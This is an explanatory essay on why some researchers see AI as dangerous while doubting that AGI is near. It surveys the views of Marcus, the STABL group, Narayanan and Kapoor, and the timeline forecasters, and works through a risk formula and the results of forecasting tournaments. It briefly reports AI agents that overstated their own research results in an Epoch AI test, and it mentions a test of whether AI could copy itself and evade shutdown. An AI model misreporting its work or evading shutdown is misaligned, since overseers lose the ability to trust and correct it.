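# How AI can be judged dangerous when artificial general intelligence is not expected soon

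## What the position says and who holds it

Some researchers think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it now, but also think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close. AGI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as capable humans. Much public argument about the dangers of AI assumes that governments should hurry if AGI is close and can wait if it is far off. These researchers reject that assumption, and their position sounds inconsistent to many people. Whether it is inconsistent depends on how several ambiguous terms are defined.

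### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary enough to change estimates of when it will arrive. The definition in *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, a December 2026 report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, requires human-level performance on *all* cognitive tasks. A system with one persistent weakness would not meet it, but would qualify if the definition required only "nearly all" tasks. A stricter standard, strong AGI, requires AI that learns, adapts, works autonomously and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does so faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field.

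A timeline is how a person spreads probability over the dates when a stated capability might arrive. Someone who gives AGI a one-in-five chance of arriving within three years can fairly call it "not imminent", meaning not expected within a few years, and still think that chance far too high to ignore. The phrase also covers claims of very different strength. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, told an audience in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, Anadolu Ajansı reported. That prediction would still be correct if AGI arrived in 2029.

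Near-term claims are about harm from systems that exist now or will within a few years. Long-run claims are about harm from much more capable systems, whenever they come, so a person who expects superintelligence in 2029 expects the long-run danger in 2029 too. The best-known long-run claims concern existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

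### The argument

Put as an argument, the position runs:

1. AI systems that fall short of AGI can do serious harm.
2. Competition among developers and among states weakens safety.
3. Rules take years to build.
4. Therefore regulation is urgent.

For the first premise, Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, named three harms: pathogens that AI helps to create, wars that AI-made disinformation starts or escalates, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. If he is right that present methods can lead to these harms, they could happen before any machine matches humans at nearly everything.

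The second premise describes a development race, in which each developer or state gains by being first and so is tempted to spend less on safety. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) gives a small example at the level of states. Technology executives met President Trump on 29 September, amid growing concern about AI models losing control and calls from researchers and lawmakers for stronger safeguards. Trump responded that the United States must not lose its lead over China. He cited the race as a reason for restraint in regulation, but this does not yet show that any laboratory cut a safety test because of it.

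The third premise rests on lead time, the years between starting work on a rule or safeguard and its taking effect. The problem came up when Marcus testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Senator Josh Hawley proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead of creating an agency, which the industry might capture. Marcus answered that lawsuits would be too slow. Hawley asked whether they would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways they would, since litigation "can take a decade or more". Marcus (2026) reprinted the exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*. Hawley had reason to doubt the speed of Congress, which by Marcus's own account had put nothing substantial to a vote in the more than three years since the hearing. The slowness of both courts and legislatures supports the premise, but it also makes the remedy harder to carry out.

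None of the premises gives a date for AGI, so a person can accept all of them while expecting it in 2028, in 2070 or never. But the argument does require that the harmful systems in the first premise exist already or arrive before rules begun today would take effect. If the first seriously harmful system were forty years away and rules took five years to write, the premises could all be true and the conclusion would still not follow.

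The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the numbered list, that new rules would prevent more harm than they cause. Much of the opposition disputes that assumption and has little to do with timelines. Marcus was replying to the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks, who, as he read them, treat legal liability for AI companies as a reason to do without regulation. He answered that aviation has both liability and regulation, and needs both. Someone could disagree with him about this and still agree with him entirely about AGI.

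A shorter argument for regulation is that AGI is dangerous and nearly here. People who make this argument often sign the same letters as people who make the longer one, and outsiders can easily confuse the two groups.

### Four combinations of danger and date

Once danger and date come apart, four combinations are possible, and by late 2026 public figures had staked out most of the ground.

Jacob Coxon thinks that AI is dangerous and that the danger is close. He worked at OpenAI for over two years and then briefly at its rival Anthropic, and in September 2026 he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the television interview that followed and a message from Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans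 within the next decade above 10%, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which means making it reliably pursue what humans intend. Someone could share Hubinger's estimate and still think AGI unlikely in the next three years, so Coxon is the clearer example of a person who thinks the danger is close.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google in 2023 and has since warned about AI, holds a similar view to theirs. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview of 6 October, Hinton thinks perhaps one or two years remain to prepare regulation and safety testing if capabilities keep rising quickly and AI begins to help develop its successors. He does not want development to stop, but he wants developers of the most advanced models to prove them safe before release, under independent assessment, as drug companies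 must with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is an optimist who thinks AGI is already here. Revell (2026) reported his declaration on 8 September in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*. Less than two weeks later, Huang put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero and urged governments to use existing laws rather than new AI regulation, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*. He called such predictions irresponsible and said they have no basis in science, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Huang has a commercial interest in both the declaration and the denial of risk, since OpenAI trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. His denial is also narrow, because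 zero risk of extinction by 2030 is compatible with a good deal of harm by then and with extinction afterwards.

It is harder to find someone who fully doubts both that AGI is coming soon and that AI is dangerous. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, comes closest. He told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the fear of machines coming alive and wiping out humanity is "complete and absolute nonsense". That view concerns what machines are like and includes no forecast, so it is an inference that he doesn't expect AGI soon. He does think near-term risks such as cybersecurity deserve public attention. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and treats AI agents (systems that take actions for their users) as another matter.

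Marcus holds the remaining combination, danger without imminent AGI.

| | AGI here or expected within a few years | AGI not expected within a few years |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees grave danger** | Jacob Coxon | Gary Marcus |
| **Sees no grave danger** | Jensen Huang | Jerry Kaplan (nearest match) |

Both questions are less clear-cut than they look in the table. Kaplan would accept a mild version of the first premise. Huang and Marcus disagree about whether AGI has arrived even though they are looking at the same products, which suggests that they partly disagree about how to define it.

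### Marcus: machines too unreliable for the power they have

Marcus's September essay was a reply to Coxon, and it denies less than its title might suggest. AI is already causing harm, Marcus wrote, and the real risks are many. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world, at present or "anytime soon". Superintelligence, he added, is "not true yet, though presumably true eventually". His main complaint is that people who predict extinction never explain how a hostile superintelligence would get from the wish to kill everyone to actually doing it, against a species that is numerous, scattered and likely to fight back. (He also charges that extinction talk has enriched the laboratories, which is a separate matter.)

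The day before, Marcus had summarized his view as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". "P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability that AI brings about an existential catastrophe, and "p(dystopia)" is his own coinage for terrible outcomes that leave people alive. In the same essay he calls for a public boycott and quotes Hubinger's estimate as a reason for one. He thinks the estimate is wrong, but he relies on Hubinger's admission that there is no plan, which matters to him whether the danger is extinction or a crippled power grid.

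In October, after *The New York Times* reported a fairly serious incident involving Anthropic's agents, Marcus (2026) went further in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*. He asked the government to order a temporary recall, as it would for a car with defective brakes, and compared the Trump administration's request for more disclosure to asking criminals for monthly reports on their crimes. A few days earlier, he had warned that AI would cost lives and called both self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

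Marcus already held these views in 2023. In March of that year he signed an open letter calling for a global pause in AI development, and about two months later he declined to sign the one-line statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023).

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan: a powerful technology in a slow society

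The second version comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who announced a new non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), on 10 November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect people and organisations to change slowly. They think the pace of change in society will depend more on diffusion, the spread of a technology from the laboratory into ordinary use, than on progress in the models.

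They present the view as a chart with two axes. The vertical axis measures how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis measures how seriously they take the bottlenecks downstream of the technology, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia. Technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks, is at the top left. Many heads of AI companies hold this belief. The three note with some surprise that several of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing down the models as the main way to keep people safe, hold it too. People who treat existing institutions as fixed and want the technology adapted to them are at the bottom right. STABL places itself at the top right, taking both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

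Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. A determinist predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and an opponent replies that clinical trials take years no matter how fast AI finds drugs. Kapoor and colleagues think the opponent is right, but they also want to ask whether drug testing itself could become faster, for instance through more use of computer simulation.

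This chart does not match the table of danger and date because "imminent" in the table refers to when a capability arrives, while Kapoor and colleagues mostly discuss when its consequences arrive. They take recursive self-improvement seriously (AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better), although they doubt the model of progress behind most forecasts of it. They belong with Marcus only in that they see serious risks and do not expect society to change suddenly.

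### Where the two versions part

Marcus doubts large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and agents, because he finds them often spectacularly correct but at other times, unpredictably, badly wrong. He would rather start again with deterministic methods than wait for the models to improve. In November, Marcus (2026) conceded in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that they may be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions that investors are spending. Kapoor and colleagues question how quickly hospitals, courts and firms can absorb the models, but do not share his doubts about the models themselves.

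The remedies differ accordingly. Marcus wants the products banned from the market until somebody makes them trustworthy. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing down can gain valuable time, but they expect highly capable models to stay widely available whatever anyone does, so they want many kinds of defence, with resilience (a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover) at the centre. Their programme includes regulation, but urgent regulation in Marcus's sense is not their main demand, and his position fits the numbered argument more closely than theirs.

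They may also disagree about how fast AI is being adopted. Marcus says that people are "rapidly" giving unreliable machines too much power, while slow adoption is central to the STABL view. Both could be right, because a company can connect an agent to the internet in an afternoon and take ten years to reorganise its work around it. If the quick step is the dangerous one, slow adoption offers less protection than it seems to, and the case for acting early is stronger.

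Both versions are open to misreading. People often mistake doubt about AGI for doubt about danger, and assume that anyone who thinks the laboratories' forecasts are inflated must think their products harmless. Marcus often complains of this, and his stock reply is that current machines worry him because they are "too unreliable", not because they are "too smart". Others hear alarm and infer a belief that AGI is about to arrive. But people who disagree about when AGI will arrive have made the same demand for drug-style approval. Hinton makes it believing that a year or two may remain, while Marcus, according to Anadolu Ajansı, made it at the same Dubai event where he predicted no AGI in 2027.

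Two people's views cannot settle the matter, and either inference could still be sound. Doubt that AGI will arrive soon would be a good reason for calm if nearly all the serious danger came only with AGI. Alarm about AI would be a fair sign that someone expects AGI soon if its nearness were the only good reason to act quickly.

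## What "not imminent" means and how well it stands in late 2026

People who say that AGI is "not imminent" may be making any of four claims, and the events of 2026 weakened some of these far more than others.

### Four claims that share a phrase

The plainest meaning of "not imminent" is that AGI is more than some number of years away. Marcus's prediction about 2027 covers only about thirteen months, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

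The claim about the route to AGI is that large language models will never reach it, however much developers improve them, so it will require another method. Marcus holds this view too. It doesn't imply a date, since someone could find a better method next year.

The slow-effects claim allows that capability may arrive quickly, but says that work and institutions will take decades to change in response.

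Finally, some people deny that AGI is a single event with a date. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that we may not know whether anyone has built AGI even after the fact, partly because the concept is imprecise. If they are right, that would help explain the disagreement between Huang and Marcus.

One of these claims can be wrong while another is right. For example, an economist might have held all four in 2025 and expected AGI around 2045. Suppose that in 2028 a laboratory releases a language model that does nearly all cognitive work about as well as capable people, and hospitals then take fifteen years to reorganise around it. She was wrong about how far off AGI was and how it would be reached, but right that its effects would be slow. If experts are still arguing in 2030 over whether the model counts as AGI, she was also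 right that the line is blurred.

Readers do confuse the claims. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's work surged, and they told their new supporters that those supporters had probably misunderstood it. Narayanan and Kapoor had never argued that capabilities would hit a wall, and they wrote that neither a weak product nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view.

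### Why effects may lag behind capability

Narayanan and Kapoor, both of Princeton University, made the fullest case for slow effects in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which is a long way from trivial. They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns the methods into products, adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider change in organisations, laws and norms. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same argument, gives each stage an example, a measure and its own speed limits:

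| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding: researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the tool helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety worries |
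| Diffusion | Highly personalised software | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms; changing laws and norms |

In law, for example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, rather than the work lawyers do every day. A company that wants to sell a legal research tool has to turn a model that is usually right into a product that a lawyer can rely on in court. Law firms then have to adopt the tool widely, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as still distant, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship.

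In medicine, the gap between how well a tool tests and how well it works in practice has already caused harm. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The example comes from the original essay. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a careful reading of that essay that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, quotes the example to explain why adoption in risky fields can lag innovation by decades.

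Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. These figures describe much weaker systems than those of late 2026, so they are more useful for illustrating the distinction than for estimating current use.

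Economic history offers firmer support. The historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam power came only after 1830, and were later and smaller than scholars had believed, according to the IMF (2025). Steam-powered industries were at first too small to lift the whole economy, and firms had to move workers into factories before they got the full benefit. Electrification later required firms to rebuild their production lines.

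The second part of the theory says that slow adoption delays invention as well as AI's effects. The program AlphaZero needed three hours of play against itself to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars took two decades, because developers had to prove each improvement on real roads and collect the data for the next one. In Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra says this loop is delayed because developers must wait for the data and because people may not want to be guinea pigs while developers fix a system's bugs. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that anyone can build strong AGI inside a laboratory.

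*Lab vs. Life* suggests several replies. AI may be flexible enough to fit existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to redesign them. New companies with few rules to follow could outcompete cautious ones, as Uber did with taxis. And some skills, notably programming, may develop quite well without feedback from the outside world. This last reply addresses only the second part of the theory.

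In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened, but judged the field to be nowhere close to it. By July 2026 this exception was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He added that he was not very worried about this, because no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. Still, the claim that AI's effects will be slow now depends partly on how close AI is to doing AI research.

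### What AI could do by December 2026

AI made its most striking advances in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours, and OpenAI published the solution on 8 September. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in papers dated 4 December.

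In software, AI capability is usually measured by time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The independent evaluator METR put it at about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. Even this result fits the distinction between capability and reliability, because a success rate that is impressive in a test of such long tasks would be alarming in a hospital.

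The evidence closest to self-improvement is an estimate Anthropic published in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Claude models.

Narayanan replied the same month that readers were concluding too much. He argued that handing a task to AI is different from automating it, and that automating tasks is different from automating the process that joins them. Even automating the process might not speed up progress, let alone lead to recursive self-improvement. He cited software engineering as a precedent. AI was writing nearly all the code for many teams, but they still needed engineers, they shipped only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remained unclear. He expects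 people to keep doing the work between tasks, because it is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over. He also pointed out that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%.

He had a deeper worry about measurement. Individual scientists have become more productive, but by most measures science as a whole has slowed. AI could make this worse if scientists all consult similar models and arrive at similar ideas.

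About six weeks later, METR published evidence on one link in that chain in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data and surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. If METR is right, automating tasks has already sped up progress at one company, though it has not yet produced an automated research process.

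The estimate is shaky. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't check METR's answer properly, though none of this shows that it is wrong.

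AI did much worse on two direct tests of research ability. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026), a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from research that people had done but not yet published. The agents handled all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers.

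AI could settle a famous problem in mathematics but not invent a training method, probably because a computer can check a proof at every step, which lets a system try millions of ideas and quickly discard the bad ones. A new training method needs slow and expensive experiments, and an open-ended paper needs someone to judge whether the question was worth asking. Most of METR's evidence from Anthropic also concerns tasks with clear answers. This is roughly the difference between AlphaZero and the self-driving car, and it suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's second mechanism is weak where answers are easy to check but still matters elsewhere. That boundary is moving, however, as Kinniment and colleagues found models also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

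Others doubt that self-improvement would run away even if AI did all the research. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, since each advance makes the next one harder to find. Part of his argument was that nobody could yet see signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, casts doubt on that point but doesn't establish how strong the loop is.

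### What the forecasters expect

In November 2025 both sides of the argument tried to write down what they shared. The authors of Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* included Narayanan and Kapoor on one side. On the other were Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence within about three years. (They agreed on several policies as well.)

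All of them expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The median year, by which a forecaster gives AGI an even chance of arriving, was 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, all later than their medians when they published the scenario. They all also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029.

Mathematical results in 2026 overtook that expectation in less than a year. One could argue that it still literally holds, because mathematics needs no experiments and so isn't science. But both the pessimists and the optimists had expected AI to still be mainly a tool for human discoverers in 2029, and it advanced faster than either group predicted. The same essay also made a forecast about AI's limits that may well hold up. None of its authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't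 reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

Kokotajlo's forecasts show how much a careful person's estimates can change. From 2022 his median for AGI was 2027, but it then slipped to 2028, to the end of 2029 and, by November 2025, to 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His forecasts then began to move earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shifted his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, citing faster growth in METR's time horizons. By August they were also trying other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon would mean coding was fully automated, or whether any finite one would.

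The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is close to strong AGI, and a range centred on 50% puts their median at about the end of 2027, years earlier than the medians of the previous November.

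Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. From METR's figures they calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive August model. This figure is sensitive to its inputs. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, measured on a logarithmic scale, the multiplier is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. With the lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other laboratories, the multiplier is 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3, which is less unlikely under that model. Most of their other methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several of them also extrapolate from Anthropic's experience.

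The group's own scorecard gives some reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. But by the November estimate, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, also shortened his forecast in November. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

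Ege Erdil, a researcher, still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an earlier Epoch AI essay by Erdil and Matthew Barnett, explains part of the reason. They argue that most of a researcher's job takes more than pure reasoning. It also requires acting over long stretches, handling many kinds of input and keeping a large body of context coherent, and AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

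| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | Strong AGI | Median 2030 |
| Larsen | November 2025 | Strong AGI | Median 2033 |
| Lifland | November 2025 | Strong AGI | Median 2035 |
| Lifland, Halstead and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matching the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
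| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The milestones differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but the record of past forecasts suggests leaning toward the earlier ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Eighteen months is a short record, though, and forecasters who correct for underestimating progress can easily end up overestimating it.

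### How each claim stands

The distance claim is now the weakest, at least when someone confidently says "more than ten years". Erdil can still defend a median of 2040, but he doesn't rule out a much earlier date, and most of the other forecasts here fall before 2031. "Probably not in the next two years" remains reasonable. A system that met the speaker's own definition of AGI before the stated year would refute the claim, so there is good reason to ask for both the definition and the year in advance.

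Marcus's claim about the route to AGI is also weaker now, because systems built on language models have done original mathematics at the highest level. He could fairly answer that these successes depend on proof-checking programs, which are deterministic methods of the kind he favours, and that the models still fail unpredictably without them. His claim would be refuted if a system with a language model at its core did nearly all cognitive work reliably. Earlier evidence against it would be a model that repeatedly passed tests like Epoch AI's, on methods it had never seen.

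The prediction that AI's effects would be slow has held up better than the idea that slow adoption must hold back invention. Even in software, where AI is strongest, Narayanan could point to modest gains in output after AI had taken over most code writing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade of their 2025 essay. A less drastic refutation would be for a heavily regulated field, such as medicine, to reorganise around AI within two or three years of AI becoming capable of the work.

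The best-supported claim is that AGI has no single date. Even the most bullish forecasters now mostly give dates for narrower milestones, such as the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The claim would fail if one system met all the rival definitions within a few months, so that Huang and Marcus agreed about what had happened. The claim is safe partly because it predicts so little, and it gives no reason to think AGI is far away, since AI could already be most of the way there if there is no clear line.

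## How the date of AGI and the danger of AI come apart

An estimate of the danger from AI depends on when AGI will arrive, how likely it is to go badly once it exists, and how much risk weaker systems pose. The total danger can therefore be large even if AGI is far off.

### A formula for total risk

For a period that runs from 2027 to some final year T, the total risk is:

R(T) = Σ p(t) × d(t) + L(T)

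The Σ means adding up p(t) × d(t) for every year t in the period. The symbols stand for:

- R(T): the chance of a catastrophe from AI, counting AGI that arrives by year T and weaker systems up to year T
- p(t): the chance that AGI first arrives in year t
- d(t): the chance that AGI, if it arrives in year t, then leads to a catastrophe
- L(T): the chance that systems short of AGI cause a catastrophe by year T

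"Catastrophe" has to mean the same thing in every term, whether that is human extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity. The formula assigns each AGI catastrophe to the year AGI arrived, even if the harm takes another decade to unfold. Adding the chances of the two kinds of catastrophe slightly overstates the total, because both could happen in the same future. When these chances are large, it is more accurate to multiply the chance of avoiding one by the chance of avoiding the other and subtract the result from 1. This assumes the two are independent.

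Someone who calls AGI "not imminent" is saying that p(t) is small for the next few years. They are making no claim about p(t) in later years, or about d(t) or L(T) at all.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Ana and Ben both think that AGI, whenever it arrives, has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. Ana gives an 80% chance that it arrives by 2035. Ben gives 10% by 2035 and 80% by 2100.

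Ana's risk from AGI by 2035 is 80% × 20%, or 16%, and Ben's is 10% × 20%, or 2%, so hers is eight times his. But by 2100 Ben's risk has also reached 16%, while Ana's cannot exceed 20% even if she is certain that AGI will arrive by then. Their estimates of the risk this century are therefore close, even though they disagree a great deal about when the danger will come.

Now suppose that weaker systems have a 0.2% chance each year of causing an equally bad catastrophe, whether or not AGI has arrived. The chance of avoiding one is 99.8% in a single year and 0.998^74, or about 86%, over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100. The risk from weaker systems alone is therefore about 14%.

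| Illustrative risk | By 2035 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, from AGI | 16% | 16–20% |
| Ben, from AGI | 2% | 16% |
| Weaker systems alone | 2% | 14% |
| Ana, in total | 17.5% | 28–31% |
| Ben, in total | 4% | 28% |

A third person, who was sure that AGI would never arrive, would still face the 14%.

A yearly risk of 0.2% is high compared with expert forecasts, at least for the worst outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, assuming slow AI progress up to 2030. Spread evenly over 74 years, that is about 0.03% a year, roughly a seventh of the 0.2% in the example. The forecast also includes the risk from any AGI that arrives later in the century.

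If catastrophe is defined to include less severe harm, the example seems to understate the risk by a wide margin. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, or about 4% a year. The superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. A single figure for "the risk from AI" therefore means little without a final year and a level of harm.

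### What happened when the two sides compared forecasts

Ana and Ben have rough counterparts among real forecasters. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields predicted threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Neither group changed the other's views much.

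In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, covers 22 participants who already disagreed strongly, eleven of them sceptical and eleven concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The concerned participants were all such experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks the two groups read, forecast and argued, in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

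The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction or any collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though persuasion by the sceptics was not the main reason. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

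Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap between their estimates. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it. The groups looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would bring their estimates together. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar body would report that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

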